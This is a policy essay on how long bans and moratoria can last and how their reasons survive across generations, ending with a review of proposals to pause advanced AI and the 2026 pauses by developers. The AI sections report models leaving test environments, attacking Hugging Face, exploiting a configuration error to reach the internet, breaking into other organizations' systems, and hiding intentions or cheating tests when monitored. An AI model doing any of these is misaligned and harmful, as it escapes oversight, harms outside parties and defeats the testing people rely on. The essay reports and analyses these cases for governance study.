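In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson objects to the amount of control a long reflection would require. He argues that many small, everyday choices add up to changes that would be impractical to reverse, and that preventing them would take something like a world government. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could also keep it going forever, and people might come to prefer a static society. Supporters can answer that they want to prevent only irreversible changes, not those that would be very hard to undo. But that line is hard to draw, because short of extinction people could reverse almost anything with enough effort.

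Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, thinks the promise of later reflection can make people complacent. In his view, if careful, well-meaning people end up in control, they will probably avoid the worst outcomes anyway. The greater danger is that people lose control of events before anyone has a chance to reflect, and keeping the choice open for wise successors does not prevent that. This is a good reason not to rely on successors to fix everything, but it is not a reason against postponing an irreversible choice that the present generation can still control.

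*The Long (Self-)Correction* proposes a stricter condition, arguing that humans are not ready to build AI or other extremely powerful technologies until they have corrected their own flaws, such as being bad at philosophy and long-term strategy. It admits that this correction may not succeed, in which case the moratorium would never end.

MacAskill has since turned to a looser aim that he calls "viatopia", a society with very little existential risk and many possible futures still open to it. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he still opposes locking in today's best guesses, because they may contain errors that nobody can yet see. *Why viatopia is important* describes one way to get there, a global constitutional convention that its members would repeatedly extend as they found more to consider. People would then decide for themselves whether to keep waiting, instead of inheriting a 10,000-year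 halt, but the restraint could lapse each time an extension was due.

### Decisions and interests

Jefferson was mainly concerned with who has the authority to decide, while Madison paid more attention to what would benefit later generations. A 2017 *Editorial* in the *Intergenerational Justice Review* reports that contributors to its previous issue sided with Madison because they thought lasting constitutions served the interests of future generations. Even if the contributors are right, people can have good reasons to want to make their own decisions, even when they decide badly.

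Respecting a later generation's decisions can conflict with protecting people's interests. Suppose 60% of a later generation wants to release a banned technology that will make many of their grandchildren ill. Making the ban hard to lift would protect the grandchildren but obstruct the majority's decision. A later generation might also keep an old ban on a harmless medicine because it wrongly believes the medicine is dangerous. Respecting that decision would leave patients untreated.

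People who impose a ban are usually confident they know what is good for their successors, and Aristotle's example is a reason to distrust that confidence. But the grandchildren who would become ill cannot vote on the release, so making the ban hard to lift would protect them from other people's decision, as well as protecting the 60% from their own mistake.

This conflict largely disappears if the technology might kill everyone, because later people must be alive to make their own decisions. It is strongest for technologies that would harm some people and help others, as most medical ones probably would.

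### How hard should it be to lift a ban?

Under Jefferson's original proposal, laws would expire automatically, so every generation would have to decide whether to renew a ban. But if one legislature failed to renew it in time, the technology could be released irreversibly, which would bind everyone who came later. His 1816 proposal of regular review is safer.

The duty to review the whaling moratorium did not produce a decision, so a law banning a technology could instead require a recorded vote on whether to keep the ban. A vote every 20 or 30 years would give each generation at least one chance to decide. Like any scheduled review, it might make the ban look temporary, but less so than a vote every five years.

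An ordinary majority is a suitable threshold for lifting a ban if later generations could withdraw the technology. If they could not, 51% of one generation might decide for everyone after it. A three-quarters threshold makes such a decision less likely but lets a minority block the change. That veto is easier to defend for Antarctic mining, which can be delayed, than for a treatment that patients need now.

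Legislators could also require two ordinary majorities for repeal, with an election in between, as Sweden does for changes to its constitution. If a temporary swing in opinion gives repeal a 10% chance of passing any one vote, and the votes are far enough apart to be independent, it has a 1% chance of passing both. A more durable majority with a 90% chance of winning each vote would still have an 81% chance of winning both, whereas a lasting 60% majority could never meet a three-quarters threshold. Parties to a treaty have no common elections, but they could require two votes ten years apart.

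## How can the reasons for a prohibition be kept alive for centuries?

A vote every 20 or 30 years lets each generation lift a ban, but those voting need to know why their predecessors imposed it. Suppose a country bans a bacterium because it multiplies in drinking water. A century later, a company proves that the bacterium cannot infect the skin or lungs. Legislators who know only that it is "dangerous" may think this answers the objection and lift the ban, although the bacterium is still as dangerous in water as ever. Or waterworks may install filters that kill it, and legislators may keep a needless ban because they don't realize that the filters address the original reason for it.

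### Chesterton's fence

In his 1929 book *The Thing*, the English writer G. K. Chesterton gave the best-known argument for learning a rule's purpose before abolishing it. He imagined a fence across a road that one reformer wants to clear away because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer tells him he might be allowed to destroy it, but only after he can say what it is for. Chesterton argued that fences don't grow by themselves, so somebody must have had a reason for putting this one up. He had no objection to removing a fence once the reformer could show that its purpose was bad or that the fence no longer served it.

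The advice to learn a fence's purpose before removing it is good when someone can still find out the purpose. But if the builders left no record, a reformer who has to state the purpose can never remove the fence, and the principle then protects every ban whose reasons people have forgotten. With a real fence, the reformer could open a gap for a month and see what happened. That kind of trial doesn't work for a technology that nobody can withdraw once it is released. The principle can also count against imposing a ban, because people usually have reasons for the practice it would stop.

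A useful rule may not have begun with anybody's reason, though Chesterton also assumed that it must have. Bitter manioc, a root that many people in the Amazon eat, contains enough cyanide to poison them unless they prepare it in several laborious steps. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people pass on this method successfully without understanding what the steps do. A reformer who asked them for the reason might hear only that this is how one prepares manioc. Someone who left out a step might notice nothing for years, since the poisoning can build up slowly. If nobody can explain a rule, that is therefore only weak evidence that the rule is useless.

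The same article argues that reasons become important when circumstances change. It uses Plato's example of a traveller who knows which road leads to the city of Larissa. A traveller who also knows why the road leads there has an advantage, presumably because they could find another way if it were blocked.

### Faster wheels without better theories

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment on whether people can improve a device they do not understand. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving weights along its four spokes. They worked in chains of five, and each saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. The wheels became faster along the chain, but later participants were no better at predicting which of two wheels would roll faster.

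In some chains, participants could also pass on a written theory, but this did not produce faster wheels. Many of the theories described only one of the two physical effects that mattered, and people who inherited such a theory tended to overlook the other.

Researchers still disagree about how much understanding contributes. According to *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, another study with the same kind of task found that understanding helped people improve the device. Researchers in Gothenburg repeated the wheel experiment and found that participants brought general technical knowledge to it (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*), so the participants may have understood more than the original design assumed.

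Even if Derex and colleagues are right, their result offers little reassurance to someone who wants a ban to last. A review of such experiments, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, explains that improvement without understanding requires people to copy the solutions that succeed. People can measure a wheel's speed within seconds. But if a technology would cause a disaster only once in 200 years, a generation that bans it and a generation that allows it will probably both see no disaster. They cannot tell from experience which policy was better, so they have to rely on reasons.

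The inherited theories point to a risk for people who record the reasons for a ban. If a country bans a technology for three reasons and later generations remember only one, they may lift the ban when that reason no longer applies, even if the other two still do.

### A relay and a priesthood

The most detailed plans for explaining a danger to distant generations concern nuclear waste. In 1981 the linguist Thomas Sebeok advised an American task force on how to discourage people from digging into buried waste for 10,000 years, or about 300 generations. In *Pandora's Box*, Sebeok (1982) expected any single message to become unreadable long before then, as Old English has become for most English speakers.

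He therefore proposed a relay. The message at the site would address only the next three generations, in modern English and familiar pictures. A second message would ask people to rewrite the warning in about 250 years, using whatever signs worked best by then, and to pass on the same request. His 1984 report, *Communication Measures to Bridge Ten Millennia*, also recommends a great deal of redundancy, so that people could still understand the warning if part of it were lost.

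Sebeok counts three generations as about 100 years, so each message might have to serve for 150 years longer than its writers had planned. The relay would also need 39 renewals to cover 10,000 years. If each had a 98% chance of success, the chance that all succeeded would be only about 45%. Missing one would not necessarily end the relay, since people might still be able to read an older message.

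Sebeok accepted that nobody could guarantee future obedience. He wanted an "atomic priesthood" to see that people renewed the warnings about nuclear waste. Its members would be physicists, anthropologists, linguists and other experts, who would choose their own successors and work independently of governments. Only they would know the truth about the waste. Everyone else would avoid the place out of superstition because of what Sebeok called a "false trail", a legend repeated in a yearly ritual.

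The plan would deliberately separate the rule from its reason. If someone dug at the site and no curse struck them, the public could stop believing the legend and would have no other reason to stay away. The priests could also use their secret to gain power, and nobody outside the committee could check whether the danger had passed. Sebeok reported that the folklore specialists he consulted knew of no precedent except the curses on Egyptian tombs, which had not deterred robbers.

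His relay does not depend on the false legend. A committee could renew an honest explanation just as often, and its successors would have a better chance of correcting any errors in it.

### The New Mexico markers

In the early 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, asked outside experts to design a system of markers that would work for 10,000 years at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a waste repository deep under New Mexico. The experts worked in two teams, one of which included an anthropologist, an archaeologist and an astronomer who searched for extraterrestrial intelligence. An earlier panel had imagined how people might come to disturb the waste.

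In *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993), experts recommended truthful messages in several forms, including text in different languages, pictures and scientific diagrams. They also recommended making the markers from materials with little recycling value, since people have often dismantled old monuments for their stone or metal.

The messages had four levels of complexity. The first would tell a visitor only that people had made something there, and the second would add that it was dangerous. The third would explain what lay below, who had put it there and why, and the fourth would give technical details. Preserving the reasons for a prohibition requires the third and fourth levels, which are also the hardest to keep intelligible. Someone who understood only the first two would know there was a danger but not how to tell whether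 it had passed.

One team's best-known idea was a "Landscape of Thorns", a field of giant spikes meant to frighten people of any culture. The experts intended it to be part of a system whose components referred to one another, so that a visitor who found one would know to look for the others.

### Why the Nuclear Energy Agency wanted several methods

From 2011 to 2018, nuclear waste managers, regulators and archivists from 14 countries studied this problem together. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019) presents their conclusions. Earlier designers had mostly wanted to scare people away from repositories, but this group preferred to give later generations enough information to make their own decisions, including whether to open a repository and remove the waste.

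The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's programme on preserving knowledge of radioactive waste repositories concluded that no single method would work over every period. It described 35 methods in nine groups, including archives, markers, time capsules, school teaching, land-use controls and international agreements. The programme had developed two of the 35 itself, both of them kinds of record. A "key information file" would explain a repository to non-specialists in one document, while a "set of essential records" would give enough detail to understand how the whole repository worked.

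The main reason to combine methods is that they fail in different ways. An archive can hold thousands of pages, but people have to know it exists and be able to interpret its contents. A marker can warn someone who has never heard of the archive, but it cannot explain much and may attract curious people. The Nuclear Energy Agency therefore recommends spreading information across different media, places and organizations, with each source pointing to others.

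To preserve the reasons for a ban, people need to replace lost records as well as keep several. Suppose five independent records explain the ban, and each has a 50% chance of being lost in any century. If nobody replaces lost records, the chance that at least one will last ten centuries is about 0.5%. If people use the surviving records to replace the lost ones every century, the chance rises to about 73%. In practice the losses may not be independent, because a war or a hostile government could destroy several records at once.

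The programme also found that most earlier publications dealt either with the years when a repository was operating or with a vague, very distant future. Relatively few tried to connect the two. That gap matters for a ban on a technology because its supporters must first preserve the reasons for the ban through the next century or two.

### What people remember after a flood

*How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) provides evidence on shorter periods, based on where people in the Czech lands founded new settlements. The study covers 1,293 towns and villages founded shortly before or after seven extreme floods on the river Vltava between 1118 and 1845. It compares how high above the nearest watercourse people founded settlements in the 25 years before each flood and in the two 25-year periods after it.

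People built higher up in the first 25 years after a flood, but over the next 25 they returned to building at about the same height as before. Fanta and colleagues conclude that memory of the flood depended on living witnesses, and that information fades unless people repeat it about once a generation.

The study is valuable because it measures what people did instead of what they said they remembered. But founders may have known about the floods and decided that living near water was worth the risk, especially once safer land became scarce. The rest of the country, meant as a comparison, showed an even larger change than the Vltava region. The researchers say this is because many of the floods affected both areas. They also found that settlements founded in the Vltava region after floods stood higher in later centuries, which might mean that some memory lasted longer, or only that people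 had begun to settle in hillier country.

Physical reminders may help. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* identifies 16 floods in those two years, of which only one, the Magdalena Flood, survived in public memory. The paper suggests that this may be because people in German towns put flood marks and plaques on prominent buildings. But they may have put them up because that flood had made the deepest impression, in which case they might have remembered it anyway. People may also remember a flood and still build where it happened.

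Japan's tsunami stones offer a more direct test, because some are inscribed with instructions about where to build. After a tsunami in 1933, residents of Aneyoshi, a hamlet on the north-east coast, put up a stone with a ban on building houses below it and a reminder of the disasters that had destroyed the hamlet. Their descendants obeyed, and the tsunami of 2011 stopped below their homes. In many other places along the coast, people had built on low ground despite similar warnings. Aneyoshi became famous because its warning worked, so it does not show how often such warnings work. Only 78 years had passed, so some residents could also have remembered the 1933 tsunami themselves.

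Some researchers claim that spoken memory can last far longer. In 2016 the geographer Patrick Nunn and the linguist Nicholas Reid collected Aboriginal stories about the sea covering land, drawn from 21 places around the Australian coast. They argued that the stories recorded the rise in sea level after the last ice age, more than 7,000 years ago. If they are right, the stories may have lasted partly because certain relatives had a duty to check that storytellers told them correctly.

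But people can invent a story about drowned land after seeing an island or a shallow reef, and a smaller, more recent flood might also have inspired one. Nunn and Reid dated the stories by working out when the sea was last low enough to fit them, which assumes that the stories describe real events. Even if the stories preserve a genuine memory, an event is easier to tell as a story than an argument about why a technology should stay illegal.

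### Texts, markers, rituals and institutions

These cases suggest different uses for the main ways of carrying a reason forward.

| Carrier | What it can preserve | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A full argument, with evidence and objections | Nobody reads it, or nobody can understand it |
| Marker | A short warning where people need it | People ignore it, misread it or take it away |
| Ritual | A story that each generation hears again | People change the story or forget what the ceremony means |
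| Institution | The ability to answer questions and correct mistakes | It closes, or its staff come to depend on the ban |

A ritual can include the reason for a practice. At the Jewish Passover meal, a child traditionally asks why this night is different from all others, and the adults answer with the story of the escape from Egypt. Families have kept the explanation attached to the practice by repeating versions of this exchange for many centuries. Repeating the explanation does not test it, however, and historians still dispute how much of the story happened.

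Texts can preserve the arguments of the losing side in a debate. When the President's Council on Bioethics divided over research cloning in 2002, it explained both the majority's case for a moratorium and the minority's case against one. A reader in 2102 will be able to see which predictions came true, whereas a law that merely forbids cloning would leave no record that anyone had made predictions.

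An institution is the only one of the four that can respond to an argument its founders did not foresee, but it is also the most likely to acquire its own reasons for keeping a ban. It would therefore be sensible to keep the texts outside the institution's control, so that outsiders can compare its current explanation with the original.

### Arguing the case again

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people come to hold even a true belief as a "dead dogma" if they never hear it challenged. They may remember the words but forget the reasons behind them. If nobody opposed an important truth, he thought, its supporters should imagine opponents and give them the best possible arguments.

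A ban's reasons might survive better if legislators had to defend it periodically, but the evidence from actual bans is mixed. Switzerland has renewed its moratorium on genetically modified crops five times, so politicians and farmers there can readily explain why they support it. But their explanation has shifted from uncertainty about the risks to public opposition and the market for food without modified ingredients.

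A moratorium can also be renewed without any argument. The International Whaling Commission has renewed its zero catch limits just by changing the dates, and a Swiss parliamentary committee skipped public consultation before one extension.

People don't always forget the reasons for a standing ban. Many Americans have forgotten the ban on supersonic flight over land, but the Federal Aviation Administration could still explain, more than 50 years later, why it had limited speed instead of noise. British researchers and regulators can explain the 14-day limit on embryo research, partly because they work with it. In both cases an organization had a practical need to understand the rule. However, neither rule has lasted a century, and that need may disappear if a ban succeeds so completely that nobody works in the field any more.

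The best arrangement may be a ban that legislators review in a full hearing about every 25 years. Someone would have to present the strongest case for repeal. The ban's defenders would have to state the original reason, admit if they now relied on another, and say what evidence would change their minds. A person who gave evidence at 35 could return at 60 and correct anyone who misremembered the last debate. The ban would stay in force unless repealed, even if the legislature failed to hold a hearing.

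Hearings that reargue a ban carry a risk when the ban rests on a taboo that discourages people from asking why. Some people who had never considered breaking the taboo would hear a skilful argument for doing so. A society might accept that risk if the alternative was to rely on a prohibition that nobody could defend. It would gain less from frequent hearings, which would repeat the risk before people had forgotten the reasons for the ban.

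### A ban has no fence around it

Nuclear waste markers are an imperfect model for warning people about a banned technology. A repository stays in one place, so a marker there can warn people who are about to dig. Someone who rediscovers a dangerous technique could be in any laboratory in the world, so the warning has to be somewhere they will already be looking, such as a textbook, a safety course or the conditions of a research grant.

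Engineers also design repositories to remain safe if everyone forgets about them, as long as nobody digs. A ban has no physical barrier like the several hundred metres of rock above a repository. People might forget both a technology and the reasons for banning it, then rediscover the technology and have to learn about the danger again. Better tools could make rediscovery more likely over time, whereas radioactive waste gradually becomes less dangerous.

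Explaining a ban can also increase the danger. A sign marking a plutonium site does not teach anyone how to make plutonium, but a detailed account of why an organism would be lethal might help someone build it. A government could publish the general reason and let only a few experts see the details. This would resemble Sebeok's priesthood without the false legend, but outsiders still could not fully check whether the experts were right to keep the ban.

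The public part of the explanation can often still be informative. The scientists who warned against mirror-image bacteria in 2024 explained that immune systems might fail to recognize them. From that, a later generation could work out what a proposal to lift the restraint would have to disprove, but not how to make the bacteria.

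## Which form do proposals to halt advanced AI take?

Like the scientists who warned against mirror-image bacteria, most people who want to halt the development of advanced AI are open to changing their minds if new evidence emerges, even when they call for an indefinite ban. Their proposals differ mainly in when the halt would begin, what would end it and who would decide.

### From six months to no end date

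In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no major laboratory paused.

Few people defended the six-month term. *Pause For Thought*, a review of an online debate held later that year about pausing AI, reports that the organizers could not find anyone to argue for it. Companies probably needed more than six months to prepare their next large models anyway. Chips would also have kept improving during the pause, so companies could have made a sudden leap when it ended. Critics call this build-up of unused computing power a compute overhang.

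Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. He and his colleague Nate Soares have since proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. Yet, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, they seem to want people to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) eventually. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses might make this safe. If that meant editing embryos, lifting the ban on AI would first require lifting the ban on embryo editing.

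The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would not be lifted until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably and strong public support for doing so. Under the second condition, voters who feared for their jobs could keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that the technology was safe.

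In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a worldwide halt until the field has "justified confidence" that work can resume without risking a catastrophe, which they think might take decades. Before the halt starts, they want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the monitoring, laws and institutions needed to stop AI development on demand.

A researcher who joined the 2023 debate under the name AnonResearcherAtMajorAILab wanted a pause to begin only when tests showed that a model had dangerous abilities. For example, a developer might have to stop once its model could complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and operate independently, with 80% reliability. The developer could resume after providing enough evidence that the danger would not arise.

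| Proposal | When the halt starts | What ends it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (March 2023) | Immediately | The passing of at least six months | The laboratories, or governments if they step in |
| Yudkowsky's moratorium (2023) | Immediately | No stated condition | Nobody named |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Immediately | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Nobody named |
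| Barnett and Scher's halt (2025) | When governments decide to use the off switch | Justified confidence that work can resume safely | Researchers in the field |
| Conditional pause (2023) | When a model reaches a threshold in tests | Evidence that the danger will not arise | Presumably a regulator |

### Should a halt wait for a dangerous test result?

The anonymous researcher argued that a later pause would give safety researchers more powerful models to study. It would also be easier to agree on, because no company would have to stop anything it was already doing. Clear evidence of danger might also persuade governments to extend the pause. *Pause For Thought* calls this kind of pause "surgical" and suggests that rivals would limit its length. A leader two years ahead of its nearest rival could stop for slightly less than two years.

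However, the test itself may be dangerous. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent left its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. A rule that stopped work only after a bad test result would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during the test. The damage was limited, but a more capable system might cause much more.

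Governments may also be unable to act quickly enough. David Manheim, who supported a pause in the 2023 debate, replied to the anonymous researcher that international agreements take years to negotiate, so governments had to start before there was a clear warning of danger. An off switch would help, since governments could prepare for a halt without deciding to have one. Barnett and Scher say it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it chooses to. But someone who fears a permanent ban could reasonably object that the same infrastructure would make one easier to enforce.

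The AI Futures Project has proposed a risk limit that would work like a repeated conditional pause. As Gan explains, outside assessors would make sure that no company created more than, say, a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe in any month. A company at the limit would have to slow down until it was safer. A company that stayed at 1% every month for a year would still create a total risk of about 11%.

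The group's other options restrict what companies do instead of how much danger they create. One is a temporary pause on improving models. Another would reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. A third would make companies use nine-month-old models for their own AI research. These rules are easier to check than a risk estimate, but the level of danger would still depend on how well safety research goes.

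### Why a temporary pause might not end

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI) argued in the 2023 debate that a temporary pause would tend to become indefinite. He thought there was a 10–50% chance that governments would impose restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

His main reason was that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. A system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so a developer required to prove safety might not manage it for decades.

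Lifting a pause would also look more dangerous to a government the longer the pause lasted, because computing power would keep getting cheaper. If its price halves every two and a half years, the same budget buys four times as much after five years and about 1,000 times as much after 25. By then, some people might also be defending the pause to protect jobs, which was not its original purpose.

Germany's nuclear moratorium, one of his examples, supports this argument only weakly, because its outcome did not depend on whether anyone could prove the plants safe.

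Barnett also argued that cheaper computing would make a long pause so hard to enforce that enforcing it would probably require a global police state. If he is also right about restarting, fear of a sudden leap would keep the pause in law even as falling computing costs made it easier to break. The pause might then bind careful companies long after it had stopped protecting anyone from careless ones.

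Other participants disputed different parts of this. Manheim did not believe that governments would indefinitely keep a policy that everyone agreed was irrelevant. Bans such as the one on supersonic flight can survive through neglect, but a ban on advanced AI would attract far more attention and have very wealthy opponents. His reply does not cover the case where safety remains impossible to prove, because people would then still think the policy was relevant. Manheim would not consider a lasting ban a failure in that case, since he wanted lasting restrictions on any system that nobody had shown to be safe. Barnett expected most advanced AI to turn out well, so much of their disagreement about the pause came from different views of how dangerous AI is.

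Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, thought governments would end a pause rather than accept a police state to maintain it. The anonymous researcher suggested that governments could also ban improvements to chips and algorithms, which would be easier than watching everyone who owned a computer. But such a ban would need much wider support, since it would affect many people who had no interest in building advanced AI.

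*Pause For Thought* also considers a world dictatorship unlikely, because treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working. It estimates that even drastic limits on computing power could delay advanced AI only from about 2040 to 2070. But it still expresses some concern, since people a century ago would have been surprised that California could nearly ban new houses without a police state.

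### A launch date or a launch policy?

Bostrom asks how long people should wait before launching superintelligence if they care only about those already alive (a person-affecting view). He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because without it, everyone alive today will eventually die.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately therefore increases life expectancy unless it has more than a 97% chance of killing everyone, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40.

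If safety research reduces the danger over time, it may be worth waiting. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe now and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m* = 1/40 before a successful launch and *n* = 1/1,400 afterwards. The best delay in years is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)],

or zero if this is negative. At that point, the extra safety from waiting a little longer no longer makes up for the deaths in the meantime. With a 50% chance of catastrophe at the start, the formula gives these results.

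| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow and need not last long if it is very fast. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, so in many of his scenarios the best policy is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

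He then supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and that seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced the danger by another fifth, and the system fails each one with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. On average, this does better than the best fixed pause.

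In the model, tests cannot make things worse, because a decision-maker who finds them useless can ignore them and launch on the best fixed date. How much they help in reality depends on how informative they are. Before any safety work, the average of the seven risks is 50%. By Bayes's rule, one pass would then lower the average to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. But the tests are poor at distinguishing between similar levels of risk. A system with a 20% risk has about a 33% chance of passing five times in a row, which is not very different from the 59% chance for a system with a 10% risk.

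The tests are also much less useful if a dangerous system can cheat. If systems at the three highest levels of risk always passed, the average risk after a single pass would be about 51%. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI research from 2025 found that a model can learn to conceal its intentions when it detects monitoring. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

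### Whose lives count

The main objection to these models is that they leave out everyone who might live later. Suppose a launch has a 32% chance of killing everyone, as in the second row of the table. Waiting another 50 years would reduce that chance to about 2%, but 71% of the people alive at the start would have died by then. The wait would be a disaster for them but might still be the right choice for humanity. Bostrom acknowledges this difference and leaves the view that counts future people for later work. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile to make extinction less likely.

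A reader of the paper raised a related objection. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as good as a certainty that 97% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that his model shows only when a launch increases life expectancy, not how much risk is acceptable. He added that killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to progress.

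This answers the charge that he recommends a 97% risk, but it doesn't make the short delays more persuasive to someone who cares about later generations. The objection is weaker against his argument that a halt should respond to evidence. People who care about the distant future would want stricter standards before a launch, but they too would gain from learning whether a system met them.

### How a short pause could go on forever

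Bostrom worries that repeated postponement could make a brief pause permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. When the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are still distant, so people repeatedly choose a later date.

This could happen even if nobody was inconsistent. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades. By the time those decades had passed, a new group with the same preference would have replaced them. Both explanations apply mainly to a halt that continues by default.

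The risk that a halt becomes permanent also depends on who imposes it. Bostrom thinks the risk is lowest when a leading company slows down voluntarily, because the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, particularly if it came from a movement that had stigmatized the idea of superintelligence. The risk is highest under a strict worldwide prohibition, because no country could continue development and put pressure on the others.

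This ranking covers only the danger of stopping for too long. Competition ends a pause whether or not anyone has made the technology safe, so the halts that are least likely to become permanent are also the most likely to end too early. Bostrom recognizes that an international agreement could avoid some problems of a national halt, such as an exemption that moves AI work into the military. He also suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

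### Pauses that developers ended themselves

In 2026 AI developers began to pause some of their own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, says the company decided to pause some work because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

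OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful actions, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), its largest planned training run remained on hold until smaller experiments provided more evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI set both conditions for resuming training and judged for itself when it had met them. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

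Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but his company would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*). The company also adopted a much smaller conditional pause. If its monitoring system raises a serious alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity that triggered it.

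OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it set no end date. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found several ways out, and the company fixed the flaws. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This pause was shorter than the earlier one, which had a two-week term.

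OpenAI again judged its own work, and it announced the restart about three weeks later, on 23 October. The day before, two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

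These pauses are weak evidence against Barnett's prediction. They ended quickly because OpenAI had to satisfy only itself, and because the September condition concerned the security of its computers. Engineers can look for holes in a network and close them, but they would find it much harder to show that a superintelligent system had no harmful intentions, which is the kind of proof Barnett had in mind.

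OpenAI's competitor Anthropic paused only part of its work after three of its models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This pause was also voluntary, so Anthropic set the terms and could decide when to resume.

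Six months earlier, Anthropic had weakened a broader promise. Its safety policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, much as the anonymous researcher had recommended. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge from a new version of the policy and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes sense if pausing would only let a less careful company overtake it. But competitors are likely to be closest when the pressure to release a model is greatest, so the new condition may rule out a pause when one is most needed. Because the policy was Anthropic's own, it could make the change without anyone else's consent.
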